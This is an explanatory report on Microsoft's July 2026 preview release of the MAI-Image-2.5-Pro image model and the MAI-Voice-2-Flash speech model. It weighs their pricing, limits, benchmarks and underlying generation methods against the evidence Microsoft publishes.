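# Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash: the July 2026 release and the evidence for its claims

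## What Microsoft released on 23 July 2026

Microsoft made two generative AI models available to customers on 23 July 2026. MAI-Image-2.5-Pro creates images from written descriptions and edits existing images on instruction. MAI-Voice-2-Flash turns text into speech. Both come from Microsoft AI (MAI), the division under Mustafa Suleyman that builds the company's own models.

Microsoft AI's announcement, *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026), recommends the image model for work where quality matters most: hero imagery (the large lead picture of an advertisement or web page), detailed editing, and pictures that need accurate text. It recommends the voice model for software that has to talk to many people and answer quickly. Microsoft AI says the voice model is twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2, the standard model in the same family, and costs 32 percent less, at $15 per million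 characters of text. The division later reissued the announcement as *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*, without the hyphens, so both spellings are in use.

Anyone can try the models on MAI Playground, a public website. Developers can add them to their own software through Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud service for renting AI models. A developer with a paid account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, picks a model from the catalogue and creates a deployment of it. The developer's program then sends requests to that deployment, and Microsoft runs the model and bills for the use. According to Microsoft's Foundry catalogue entry, *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro*, customers can pay as they go or reserve capacity in advance.

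Foundry offers models from many suppliers. In mid-May 2026, Microsoft's retirement schedule for the service covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. It included GPT-Image-2, the April 2026 OpenAI image model that Microsoft uses as the baseline for its best-known cost claim. Foundry customers could therefore choose between Microsoft's new image model and its main rival, but only GPT-Image-2 had reached general availability, the stage at which Microsoft offers a model on its full terms.

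The July models were in public preview, the stage before general availability. Microsoft (2026) says in its guide to the image models in Foundry that previews have no service-level agreement (the contractual promise about uptime) and that some features may be missing or limited. It advises against using them for production workloads, meaning software that people depend on. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* (2026), Microsoft's lifecycle policy guarantees at least 30 days' notice before a preview model is retired and at least 60 days' notice for a generally available one.

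MAI-Image-2.5-Pro seems to have been unfinished when Microsoft released it as a preview. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026), published the same day, gives the training dates as 17 April 2026 to "Ongoing". It also describes Foundry access as a private preview still expanding into a public one, though the announcement presents the public preview as already open. However, the preview label does not reliably show whether Microsoft itself trusts a model. The base MAI-Image-2.5 was also still in preview on 4 September, about six weeks after Microsoft AI announced that it was running in production in PowerPoint. The preview terms limit what Microsoft promises to outside customers, but they evidently do not stop the company from using a model in its own software.

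Developers usually pay for language models by the token, which is a word or part of one. Image models are priced the same way. The model converts each picture into some number of tokens, and Microsoft charges one rate for input pictures and another for output pictures. MAI-Image-2.5-Pro costs $106 per million image output tokens, so a picture of 1,000 tokens would cost 10.6 cents and one of 4,000 tokens would cost 42.4 cents. Two models with the same rate can therefore produce quite different bills, depending on how many tokens each uses per picture.

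The other unit is GPU cost, which is what a model's operator spends on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, to answer requests. Operators can set customer prices independently of this cost. Microsoft AI reports GPU costs up to 84 percent lower in PowerPoint, but that saving is Microsoft's, and a developer renting the same model does not necessarily pay 84 percent less than for GPT-Image-2. Microsoft had used this measure before, when *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) promoted a speech recognition model on a GPU cost roughly 50 percent lower.

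### The releases that led up to July

Microsoft AI introduced its first in-house models, a speech generator called MAI-Voice-1 and a text model called MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* includes the release text. Microsoft put MAI-Voice-1 straight into audio features of Copilot, its AI assistant, and put MAI-1-preview on LMArena (later renamed Arena), a website where visitors compare the outputs of competing models and vote for the better one.

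Microsoft's image models came next. MAI-Image-1 entered LMArena's rankings in the top ten. MAI-Image-2 followed in March 2026, and eWeek's *Microsoft Launches MAI-Image-2, Its Most Advanced AI Image Model Yet* (2026) called it the company's second major step in image generation. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2* described a rollout in Copilot and Bing Image Creator, with API access at first limited to selected customers such as the advertising group WPP.

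That changed on 2 April 2026, when Suleyman (2026) presented MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-2 together in *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*. Despite the title, only the transcription model was new. The other two had been in Microsoft's products for some time, but now any developer could pay to use them.

Microsoft AI announced its largest batch of models before July on 2 June 2026 at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the text of Microsoft AI's keynote, lists seven models "across image, voice, transcription, thinking, and coding", starting with MAI-Image-2.5 and its cheaper, faster variant, MAI-Image-2.5-Flash. MAI-Voice-2-Flash was also among the seven, so it had been public for seven weeks when the July preview opened. The only new name on 23 July was MAI-Image-2.5-Pro.

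Foundry uses dates as version numbers, and MAI-Image-2.5-Pro is dated 19 June, only 17 days after MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Image-2.5-Flash (2 June). Microsoft AI's launch post for those two variants, *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, presented the base model as the one for "maximum fidelity". In July, seven weeks later, Microsoft gave that role to the Pro variant and made the base model the middle option.

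### What has happened to the two models since

Microsoft announced MAI-Image-2.6 on 10 August, eighteen days after releasing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, according to a post by the testing firm Artificial Analysis reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6-Preview takes the top image editing rank* (2026). The new model and a Flash variant entered public preview on Foundry around 4 September. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026) called MAI-Image-2.6 "our strongest image model yet", a phrase also used for MAI-Image-2.5 in June.

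On 27 October Microsoft (2026) announced that MAI-Image-2.6 and MAI-Image-2.6-Flash were generally available. It recommended MAI-Image-2.6 for complex edits, text rendering and finished campaign images, nearly the same uses it had given for MAI-Image-2.5-Pro in July. The same day it showed the next generation, MAI-Image-2.7-Preview. *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the model as limited to image editing so far, with no price or API access yet.

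Microsoft AI released the full MAI-Image-2.7 on 17 November, as one of the seven releases in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). 杨 (2026) reported on the Chinese technology site DoNews that the model and a Flash variant had opened in public preview on Foundry. By December, Microsoft AI's product page for image models, *MAI Image 2.7*, showed those two and no older models. Neither the 2.6 nor the 2.7 generation launched with a Pro variant.

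Microsoft has superseded MAI-Image-2.5-Pro twice, and there is no sign that the model ever left preview. Microsoft still listed it as a preview on 4 September, and the October announcement of general availability covered only the 2.6 models. It is less clear whether customers can still rent it. On 6 December, KBY Technologies counted 29 models on Foundry's retirement schedule that were due to stop working between 7 December and 31 January, none of them an MAI image or voice model. A withdrawal in those weeks is therefore unlikely, but the count covered only upcoming retirements, so Microsoft could already have retired the model in the autumn.

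MAI-Voice-2-Flash has stayed current for longer. In November, the menu of Microsoft AI's website still linked to MAI-Voice-2 as the current text-to-speech model, so nothing had yet replaced the July model's generation. The menu also listed a newer product, MAI-Realtime-1, but that model takes speech rather than text as input and responds with speech. It remains unclear whether MAI-Voice-2-Flash has moved from preview to general availability.

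### Why Microsoft sells several versions of one model

Microsoft AI says it builds families of models because customers want different things from them. Its examples are a creative studio "chasing maximum fidelity" and a customer service centre that handles millions of calls a day. The studio may need a handful of pictures for a campaign. Somebody looks at each one, a wait does little harm, and generating a picture costs little compared with paying the people working on it. In a call centre, the model must generate every sentence the software speaks, callers hear any delay as an awkward silence, and small differences in price add up. A spoken reply of 200 characters costs 0.3 cents with MAI-Voice-2-Flash and, if Flash is 32 percent cheaper as Microsoft says, about 0.44 cents with MAI-Voice-2. A million such replies would cost $3,000 with Flash and roughly $4,400 with MAI-Voice-2.

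The studio is buying pictures and the call centre is buying speech, so they would never choose between the same models. The trade-off is easier to see within one medium. In its October post on the 2.6 models, Microsoft gave the example of a retail team preparing seasonal advertisements. The team uses the Flash variant for early drafts and revisions, most of which it will discard, and switches to the standard model for the final images that carry text. The three variants of MAI-Image-2.5 follow the same logic, with Flash for high volume, the base model in the middle, and Pro for pictures that will be printed large.

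The reasoning applies at least as much to Microsoft's own use of its models. The division writes of giving "every product the right balance of quality, speed, and cost", and most of the July announcement is about Microsoft's products. It also covers MAI-Transcribe-1.5, which was not part of the release but now transcribes multilingual recordings for Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for clinicians.

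### What the announcement claims

The claims in the announcement are of three kinds, and they rest on different evidence.

- **Quality.** Microsoft AI calls MAI-Image-2.5-Pro its "highest-fidelity image model to date", a comparison with its own earlier models only, and gives no leaderboard score for it. The supporting testimonial comes from Rob Reilly, global chief creative officer of WPP, the same company that had early access to MAI-Image-2. For MAI-Voice-2-Flash the claim is that it keeps the natural rhythm and the sound quality of MAI-Voice-2.
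- **Cost.** Some of these figures are list prices, which anyone can check. Others are reductions in GPU cost inside Microsoft, up to 84 percent for images and up to 89 percent for speech, which only Microsoft can measure.
- **Use in products.** Microsoft AI reports that its models now run in Bing, PowerPoint, OneDrive, Dynamics 365 and Azure, and for some of these it adds results from live use.

Microsoft AI reported image results from products only for the base MAI-Image-2.5, not for MAI-Image-2.5-Pro. The two names are easy to confuse because the announcement leads with the Pro variant, and some of the press did confuse them. Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Announces New Model Variants, Minor Shift Away from OpenAI* says Bing Image Creator runs on MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, but Microsoft AI had named MAI-Image-2.5.

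## How the image model generates and edits pictures

As far as Microsoft's documents show, MAI-Image-2.5-Pro works the same way as the base MAI-Image-2.5. Microsoft AI describes Pro as a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a picture in gradual steps, and says it trained the network with a "flow-matching loss". The *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the base model in nearly identical words. Neither card gives a formula for Microsoft's version of flow matching, but the general procedure is clear because other developers have published this standard method in detail.

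### From noise to a picture

A digital picture is a list of numbers that give the colour of every pixel. If a computer fills that list with random numbers, the result looks like static on an old television. A flow-matching model turns static into a picture by changing all the numbers a little at a time.

During training, the developer takes a real picture with its caption, generates a sheet of static of the same size, and blends the two in a random proportion. The network receives the blend and the caption. It has to predict a velocity: the direction and speed at which each number should change for the static to end up as the picture. The developer has both the static and the picture, so the correct velocity is simply the picture minus the static. The basic loss measures how far the prediction is from that:

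L(θ) = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c; θ) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖², with xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

- x₀ is the static and x₁ is the training picture.
- t is a point between 0 (pure static) and 1 (the finished picture), which the computer picks at random each time.
- xₜ is the blend at that point.
- c is the caption.
- θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- v is the velocity that the network predicts.
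- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the list.
- E is the average over many pictures, sheets of static and values of t.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in the static and 0.1 in the picture. At t = 0.25, a quarter of the way from the static to the picture, the blend has a value of 0.7. The correct velocity is −0.8. If the network predicts −0.5, the error is 0.3, which adds 0.09 to the loss. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce such errors.

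After training, the computer generates a picture from fresh static, without an original. It runs the network to get a velocity, moves every number a short way in that direction, and runs the network again on the result. With steps of length h, each new blend is xₜ + h · v(xₜ, t, c; θ). Twenty steps of 0.05 turn the static into a finished picture. Mathematicians call this integrating a velocity field, because the network gives a velocity for every possible blend and the program follows it.

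A single large step is not enough, even though the training blends all lie on straight lines, because the network cannot tell from pure static which picture lies at the other end. Thousands of pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and the squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average of all the possible velocities. One large step would therefore produce the average of all those pictures, a brownish blur. After a short step, the blend might contain a faint dark shape on the left, which rules out many of the pictures and makes the next prediction more specific. Layout tends to settle early and fine detail late.

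More steps also take more GPU time. Every step runs the whole network, so 40 steps take about twice as much as 20. Developers can train a network further so that it needs fewer steps, but the images usually lose some detail or variety.

The prompt influences every step, because the network uses it each time it computes a velocity. In most current models, a language network called a text encoder first turns the words into vectors. Many systems then strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance, which computes the velocity once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. This makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but each step takes about twice as much computation, and too much guidance produces harsh, oversaturated colours.

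The explanation above describes the general method. For MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, Microsoft AI confirms only the starting noise, the flow-matching loss, the text prompt and "diffusion inference", which probably means the stepwise procedure above. It also says the model has 20 billion "non-embedding" parameters, a count that excludes the table of vectors representing the input tokens. The *MAI Image 2 Model Card* gave only a range for the previous generation, 10 to 50 billion. Microsoft AI does not disclose the number of steps, the text encoder, whether the model uses classifier-free guidance, or how much computing power training took.

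Customers cannot choose these settings either. In its June 2026 guide to the image models, which covered the base model and Flash, Microsoft listed every field of a request: the deployment name, the prompt, the width and height of a new picture, and the source picture for an edit. Many openly available models also let users set the number of steps, the guidance strength and the random seed that determines the static. Without a seed field, a developer cannot start from the same static twice, so repeating a prompt will normally give a different picture.

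Microsoft's Foundry catalogue lists an output limit of 4,096 tokens for Pro, which may reflect the model's internal design. In most models of this kind, an encoder compresses each small block of pixels into a vector, the network works on the vectors, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains exactly 4,096 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, a common block size in published models. The match could be a coincidence, since 4,096 is also a common output limit for text models.

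### How an edit works

Editing adds the existing picture as an input, so the velocity depends on the current blend, the instruction and the source picture. Developers usually train for this with examples of a picture, an instruction and the correctly edited result, which takes the place of x₁ in the loss. Copying the source gives the smallest error in the parts of the picture that the instruction doesn't ask to change, so the network learns to copy them. The captioned pictures that Microsoft AI describes as its training data would not be enough for the network to learn this, so the company presumably also used before-and-after examples. Some other systems edit by adding a moderate amount of static to the source picture and generating from there. Microsoft does not say which approach it takes.

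For example, a designer might submit a concert poster with a saxophonist, the line "FRIDAY 12 JUNE" and some small print at the bottom, along with an instruction to change the date to "SATURDAY 13 JUNE". The program encodes the poster and the instruction and generates fresh static. A rough layout appears in the first steps. The source picture leaves little doubt about what belongs in most parts of the poster, so the averaging that blurs early predictions in ordinary generation does little harm there.

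The date line is harder because the source picture shows "FRIDAY" but the instruction specifies "SATURDAY", and the network has to give priority to the instruction in that one place. The new word is also two letters longer, so the line needs smaller type, tighter spacing or more width. The letters sharpen in the later steps. They should match the old typeface and ink, and the paper texture has to fill any gaps left by the old letters. The decoder then produces the finished picture.

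The model redraws the whole poster. Many image editors let the user mark the area to change with a mask, and can then paste the original pixels back everywhere else. The request fields in Microsoft's June guide do not include a mask, so the model has to infer the area from the words, and the saxophonist stays the same only as far as the model reproduces the original accurately. Microsoft may also paste original pixels back, but it describes no such step. Microsoft AI says that the base MAI-Image-2.5 can replace an object or a line of text "without changing the rest of the image". This is best understood as what the model usually achieves, so a designer would still need to check the poster's small print.

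Repeated edits are riskier because each one starts from the previous output, so small errors can build up. Microsoft AI claims strong consistency "across iterative edits" for both the base model and Pro, but publishes no measurement of it.

Some edits require details that the source picture does not contain. Microsoft AI lists removing motion blur among the strengths of both models, but if blur has wiped out the digits on a licence plate, the model will fill in digits that look right. In its June launch post, Microsoft AI warned that MAI-Image-2.5 "may produce plausible but inaccurate or misleading visual details" and advised customers to review pictures before using them in legal, medical or news work.

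When a model adds an object to a picture, the object's shadow and perspective have to fit the existing scene. Microsoft AI says both models reason "across objects, scene structure, lighting, scale, and spatial positioning". That description fits two different designs. In some recent systems, a language model writes a plan before the image network starts, which could fairly be called reasoning. An image network can also learn how shadows usually fall from its training examples, without a separate planning stage.

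### Why legible text is difficult

Earlier image generators were notorious for shop signs full of gibberish, partly because the loss treats all pixels alike. Readers overlook a slightly misplaced leaf but immediately notice an "A" without its crossbar, which is no longer a letter. The crossbar covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely raises the loss. Averaging also hurts text more than scenery, because a shape halfway between two clouds usually still looks like a cloud, but a shape halfway between an "O" and an "R" isn't a letter.

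The network also receives the prompt as tokens, which makes spelling awkward because a common word like "Saturday" is often a single token. The network gets vectors for the whole word, not its eight letters, so it has to learn from examples how each word looks in print. This works better for common words than for unusual surnames or invented brand names.

Small letters are also harder to preserve. If a poster 60 centimetres tall fills the height of a picture 1,024 pixels tall, letters 5 millimetres high are only about nine pixels tall, less than one 16-pixel block. A model that compresses pictures can lose the shapes of such letters in the encoder, so the small print may come back garbled even when the instruction concerned only the date.

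Microsoft AI claims improved text on labels, posters, packaging and signs for both models. There is some evidence for the base model in the Microsoft AI card, which reports an Elo score for text rendering of 1278, based on human raters' preferences, against 1186 for MAI-Image-2 and 1069 for MAI-Image-1. The gain of 92 points over MAI-Image-2 is the largest in any of the seven categories (the overall gain was 64) and means raters would prefer the newer model's picture about 63 percent of the time. However, the raters judged how well a picture matched the prompt and how good it looked. Nobody counted spelling mistakes, so an attractive poster with a misspelt word could still have won.

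The Pro card has no scores. In July Microsoft AI supported the claim for Pro only with a testimonial from Reilly, who called the accuracy of the model's text "a real breakthrough". Microsoft AI does not explain what it changed to improve text in either model. Developers can improve text in several ways, including with text encoders that preserve spelling, captions that quote the words visible in a picture, and finer compression.

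### Documented limits

The figures below come from Microsoft's model cards and guides of June to October 2026. The last column shows the successor, MAI-Image-2.6, for comparison.

| | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | MAI-Image-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry version | 2 June | 2 June | 19 June | 31 July |
| Non-embedding parameters | Not given | 20 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
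| Largest output (pixels) | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 2,359,296 |
| Source pictures per edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | Up to 5 |
| Text limit (tokens) | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

The pixel limit equals a square of 1,024 by 1,024. Other shapes are possible, but in June Microsoft required at least 768 pixels on each side, which limits the longer side to 1,365. The widest picture is therefore almost exactly 16:9, so a customer who wants a long web banner has to crop the picture. Atlas Cloud, which resells access to Pro, gives the same minimum and a maximum of 1,360. That is the largest multiple of 16 that fits, which is a little more evidence for blocks of 16 pixels. Atlas Cloud also gives 1,280 by 720 as a valid size, although 720 is below its own minimum.

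These limits are low for a model meant for finished, high-quality pictures. At 300 pixels per inch, a common standard for print, 1,024 pixels cover less than 9 centimetres. A full A4 page would need more than eight times as many pixels as Pro can produce, so a designer would have to enlarge the picture with other software. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) lists a higher limit of 1,536 by 1,536, which is still far too low for an A4 page at that standard.

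The June guide allows one source picture per edit, as a JPEG or PNG file, and the output is always PNG. Scenario's *MAI Image 2.5*, a help page from another reseller, also lists one picture per edit for Pro and warns that uploading several may fail, even though the technical interface has room for twelve. A customer who wants to put a handbag from one photograph into the street from another therefore has to combine the photographs beforehand or describe either the handbag or the street in words. Microsoft allows up to five reference pictures with MAI-Image-2.6.

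Microsoft's documents give different limits for prompt length. The model cards and the June guide give 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 English words. The Foundry catalogue lists a context window of 131,072 tokens for both Pro and the base model, *MAI-Image-2.5*. The lower figure is safer to plan with, though few image prompts need to be that long.

Rate limits are more likely to matter. In June, paying customers could send the base model 2 to 12 requests a minute, depending on their tier, compared with 9 to 90 for the older MAI-Image-2. Flash had the same quotas as the base model, even though Microsoft AI presents it as the variant for fast, large-scale work. Customers could apply for higher quotas.

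### What sets Pro and Flash apart

Microsoft AI says little about how it made Flash cheaper and faster. It calls the next generation's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash "an optimized version" of MAI-Image-2.6 in the card for that generation. Common optimisations are to take fewer steps, to store the parameters with less numerical precision, or to train a smaller network to imitate the larger one. Microsoft may have used any of these for MAI-Image-2.5-Flash. A more efficient model need not be much faster. Microsoft described the earlier MAI-Image-2e as four times more efficient than MAI-Image-2 but at most 22 percent faster.

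The difference between Pro and the base model is less clear. Their cards list the same parameter count, text limit, pixel limit, strengths and training dates. MAI-Image-2.6 has the same size and training start date, with training ending on 22 July, so all three may be successive versions from a single training run. This is only a guess, because Microsoft AI evidently reuses text from one card to the next. The 2.6 card still includes a promise of an update "as training completes", although it already gives the date training ended.

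If the base model and Pro are the same size, Pro's higher fidelity must have another cause. Microsoft AI could have trained Pro for longer or refined it on a smaller set of excellent pictures. It could also let Pro take more steps for each picture, or generate several candidates and return the best. Microsoft charges more than twice as much for Pro's output tokens as for the base model's. That fits the last two explanations, which involve more computing per picture, but Microsoft could also charge more for better pictures that cost it no more to make.

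## How the voice model turns text into speech

Microsoft AI discloses less about how its voice models work than about how its image models do. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) lists the standard model's inputs (a transcript, a recording of the voice to imitate, and optional annotations) and its output (24 kHz mono audio), but does not give its architecture or parameter count. The catalogue entry for the cheaper model, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026), is no more specific. Most current speech generators work in the same few stages, though, and the MAI models probably do too.

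### From text to a waveform

Digital audio is a list of numbers that record how air pressure rises and falls. At 24 kHz, each second takes 24,000 numbers. Developers usually have one network turn the text into a much shorter description of the sound and another turn that description into audio, which avoids computing all the numbers directly from the text.

To speak the sentence "Your refund of $48.20 will arrive on Tuesday," text-to-speech software first writes the amount out as "forty-eight dollars and twenty cents". Some systems then convert the words into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language, while others let a neural network learn pronunciation from spelling.

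The main network turns the text into an internal representation of speech. This can be a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each band of frequencies is in each short slice of time. It can also be a sequence of audio tokens. To get tokens, developers train a separate network, called a neural codec, to compress recordings into codes from a fixed table and restore them. Generating speech then works much like generating text:

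p(a | x, s) = p(a₁ | x, s) · p(a₂ | a₁, x, s) · … · p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, x, s)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the audio tokens, x is the text and s is the sample of the speaker's voice. The network is trained on real recordings and their transcripts to give a high probability to the token that came next. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.39 for a probability of 25 percent and 0.69 for 50 percent. To speak a new sentence, the program draws one token at a time and feeds each back into the network before drawing the next.

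A decoder, usually called a vocoder when it works from spectrograms, then produces the 24,000 numbers a second. In many systems it can start before the main network has finished the sentence, so the listener hears the beginning while the computer is still generating the rest.

Prosody, which is the rhythm, stress and pitch of speech, is the hardest part to get right. Writing leaves most of it out. A person might stress "refund" to correct a caller who expected a replacement, or "Tuesday" to correct one who expected the money on Monday. The network learns from recordings which patterns go with which sentences, and it can have the same averaging problem as an image model. If half the speakers raise their pitch on a word and half lower it, a network that predicts the average keeps the pitch level, which none of them did. Many older synthetic voices sound flat partly for this reason. Drawing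 tokens at random commits the program to one pattern, which the later tokens continue. Flow matching, the method behind the MAI image models, also works for spectrograms.

The choice of training recordings also affects how a voice model sounds. Baker argues in *Introducing Bland Speech v3* that models trained on audiobooks and voiceovers learn to perform, while models trained on real conversations learn to hesitate and change pace. Baker's company sells a rival model trained on conversations, so this is partly advertising, but one of the examples is convincing. "Sure, I can help with that" should sound quick after a routine request and slower after a caller has described a difficult problem. Those words alone don't give a speech generator enough information to choose the right pace.

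Developers can supply some of the missing context. Microsoft says that with MAI-Voice-2 they can name a style, such as happiness, and set its strength. Microsoft AI says Flash also lets them control tone, delivery and emotion for each turn of a conversation. In a voice agent, the language model that writes the reply could also choose the style, since it has access to the whole conversation.

### One turn of a telephone call

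People in conversation usually answer each other within a few tenths of a second. A caller can't see that the other side is thinking, so they may take a long silence for a dropped line and speak just as the answer begins. Real-time conversation benefits from a delay below 500 milliseconds, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the voice agents people preferred in its tests tended to respond quickly, but they also tended to sound more natural, so speed may not have been the main reason.

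In a typical voice agent, MAI-Voice-2-Flash runs last, after a speech recogniser and a language model. When a caller asks "Where's my refund?", the software must first decide whether the caller has finished. Microsoft's *How to use the Voice Live API* gives the default wait as 500 milliseconds of silence. Meanwhile, the recogniser turns the question into text. 李 reports in *微软上新三款语音AI模型* that one of Microsoft's newer recognisers, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, delivers its final text about 130 milliseconds after the speaker stops, so the transcript can be ready before the wait ends.

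The language model then reads the transcript, looks up the refund in the company's billing system and writes a reply. This can easily be the slowest step. As soon as the first sentence is complete, the software can pass it to the speech generator and play the audio while the language model writes the rest.

Microsoft AI has published no delay in milliseconds for MAI-Voice-2-Flash. Its *MAI Voice 2.1* gives delays for the successors released on 1 October, about 550 milliseconds for MAI-Voice-2.1 and about 45 for MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash. If the language model took 400 milliseconds to write its first sentence, the caller would wait about 1.45 seconds with the standard version and 0.95 with Flash, before adding any network delay. The half-second difference is noticeable, but the shorter wait is still nearly twice the 500-millisecond target, and the voice model accounts for almost none of it. Developers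 can shorten the silence setting, but the agent may then interrupt callers who pause to find an order number.

The delay before the first sound is different from the speed of generation after it. The older MAI-Voice-1 generates a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU, according to Microsoft's *About MAI-Voice-1*. Once speech has started, this speed doesn't help callers, who still listen at normal speed, but it lets the operator serve more calls with each GPU. This may partly explain the GPU savings of up to 89 percent that Microsoft AI reports from its own call-centre product.

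### What Azure Voice Live adds

Azure Voice Live puts the three models behind a single connection, so a developer doesn't have to connect them by hand. The developer's program sends in the caller's audio and gets the agent's audio back. Microsoft's *What is the Voice Live API?* also lists noise suppression, echo cancellation (which stops the agent from mistaking its own voice for the caller's), and detection of interruptions and the end of a turn.

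By default, Voice Live uses the volume of the caller's voice to detect when their turn has ended. An alternative setting also uses the meaning of the words, so a pause after "My order number is…" need not end the turn. Developers can also have the service ignore sounds such as "mm" and "yeah" while the agent is talking, since otherwise a caller who was only showing attention could cut the agent off.

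Voice Live has three price tiers, based on the language model the developer picks. Microsoft's overview predates Flash and lists no separate rate for it, so Flash's list price may not apply in Voice Live.

Microsoft made its platform for building voice agents generally available in November (Microsoft, 2026). Developers can replay a slow call and see whether the delay came from recognition, the language model, a lookup in another system or speech generation. The platform also offers speech-to-speech models, which take in audio and produce audio directly, so they don't need a separate voice model like Flash. These models aren't always faster. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports delays of 1.12 to 2.33 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, depending on how much it reasons.

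Listeners may still prefer speech-to-speech models. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* ranks agents by blind votes after live conversations. The top speech-to-speech model, from Google, has an Elo score of 1,046, while the standard chain of three models from the voice company ElevenLabs has 937. At that gap, people would choose Google's model about 65 percent of the time. This compares only two products, and a chain with a different voice or language model could do better.

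### Languages, voices and length

Microsoft AI gives these specifications for the two models. The exception is Flash's audio format, which comes from the reseller page OpenRouter's *MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026).

| | MAI-Voice-2 | MAI-Voice-2-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million characters | $22 | $15 |
| Languages | 15 | 15 |
| Regional variants (locales) | 18 | 18 |
| Audio format | 24 kHz mono | 24 kHz mono |
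| Recording needed to copy a voice | 5–60 seconds | 5–60 seconds |
| Maximum audio length | Not given | Not given |
| Long narration, several speakers | Listed as strengths | Not listed |
| Uses where delay is critical | Out of scope | Main purpose |

The languages include English, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, but not Japanese or Arabic. Microsoft's documentation lists 46 ready-made voices for MAI-Voice-2. Many of them offer 18 styles, such as "jealous" and "whispering", but the Hungarian and Romanian voices offer none. There is no comparable list for Flash.

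Both models can also copy a voice from a short recording, without further training. Microsoft requires approval and the speaker's recorded consent. Its documents give different lengths for the recording; the length in the developer documentation for MAI-Voice-2 is 10 to 120 seconds. For Flash, Microsoft AI recommends a natural, conversational recording with moderate energy, presumably because the model copies the delivery along with the voice.

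MAI-Voice-2 is probably a better choice than Flash for narrating an audiobook. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) promises a stable voice across long recordings, and the company makes no such promise for Flash.

Microsoft AI's claim that Flash is twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2 is hard to check because the company does not say what it measured, which could be the delay before the first sound or the time needed to generate a whole clip. The October models' delays differ by a factor of twelve, so Microsoft either measured something else in July or has since made Flash much quicker. OpenRouter reports a median of 0.88 seconds before playback of MAI-Voice-2-Flash can start, but that includes more than the model's own computing time, and there is no matching figure for MAI-Voice-2.

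The October release also means Microsoft superseded MAI-Voice-2-Flash ten weeks after its preview opened. The website menu that still showed MAI-Voice-2 in November was evidently out of date. OpenRouter will stop accepting requests for MAI-Voice-2-Flash after 31 December 2026. This may be only the reseller's decision, since KBY Technologies' December count of upcoming Foundry retirements included no MAI voice model.

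### What a minute of speech costs

The 32 percent discount is easier to confirm, because it matches the $22 per million characters that Microsoft AI charges for MAI-Voice-2.

The cost per minute depends on how fast the voice speaks. At 150 words a minute and six characters a word, including the space, a minute of English takes about 900 characters. That minute would cost about 1.4 cents with Flash and 2 cents with MAI-Voice-2. Baker equates 133,000 characters with a little over two hours of speech, or nearly 1,100 characters a minute. At that pace, a minute costs about 1.6 cents with Flash.

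If the agent talks for half of a ten-minute call, the speech costs about 7 cents at the slower pace. Using Flash instead of MAI-Voice-2 saves the company about 3 cents on the call. Transcribing all ten minutes with MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming would cost 9 cents at its promotional price of $0.54 an hour, according to 李. The language model and the telephone line are extra.

### Listening tests

MAI-Voice-2 has done well in one outside test, Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*. Listeners hear two unlabelled clips of the same text and pick the one that sounds more human. The texts are 500 unpublished prompts in American English, most no longer than about 40 words, adapted from transcripts of real conversations and simulated bank calls. Design Arena keeps the speakers' hesitations and false starts in the prompts, and includes human recordings of every prompt among the clips.

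In Baker's chart of the results, MAI-Voice-2 ranks second among 13 models, with an Elo score of 1224. Baker's own Bland Speech v3 leads with 1365, and xAI's Grok TTS is third with 1156. The human recordings score 1500. At these scores, listeners would pick MAI-Voice-2 over Grok TTS about 60 percent of the time, but over a real person only about 17 percent. Bland Speech v3 costs the same as Flash, $15 per million characters, so it is a better-rated option for customers who care mainly about realism in American English.

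Microsoft AI's own test had a very different result. Across 11 languages, 45.5 percent of 2,222 responses favoured MAI-Voice-2, 44 percent favoured the human recording, and the rest were ties. The voices had different tasks in the two tests. Microsoft AI does not describe its texts, but if they were polished sentences, reading them would have been easier for the model than imitating someone who stumbles and starts again. Design Arena's test is better evidence for how the model would sound in a telephone conversation, at least in American English.

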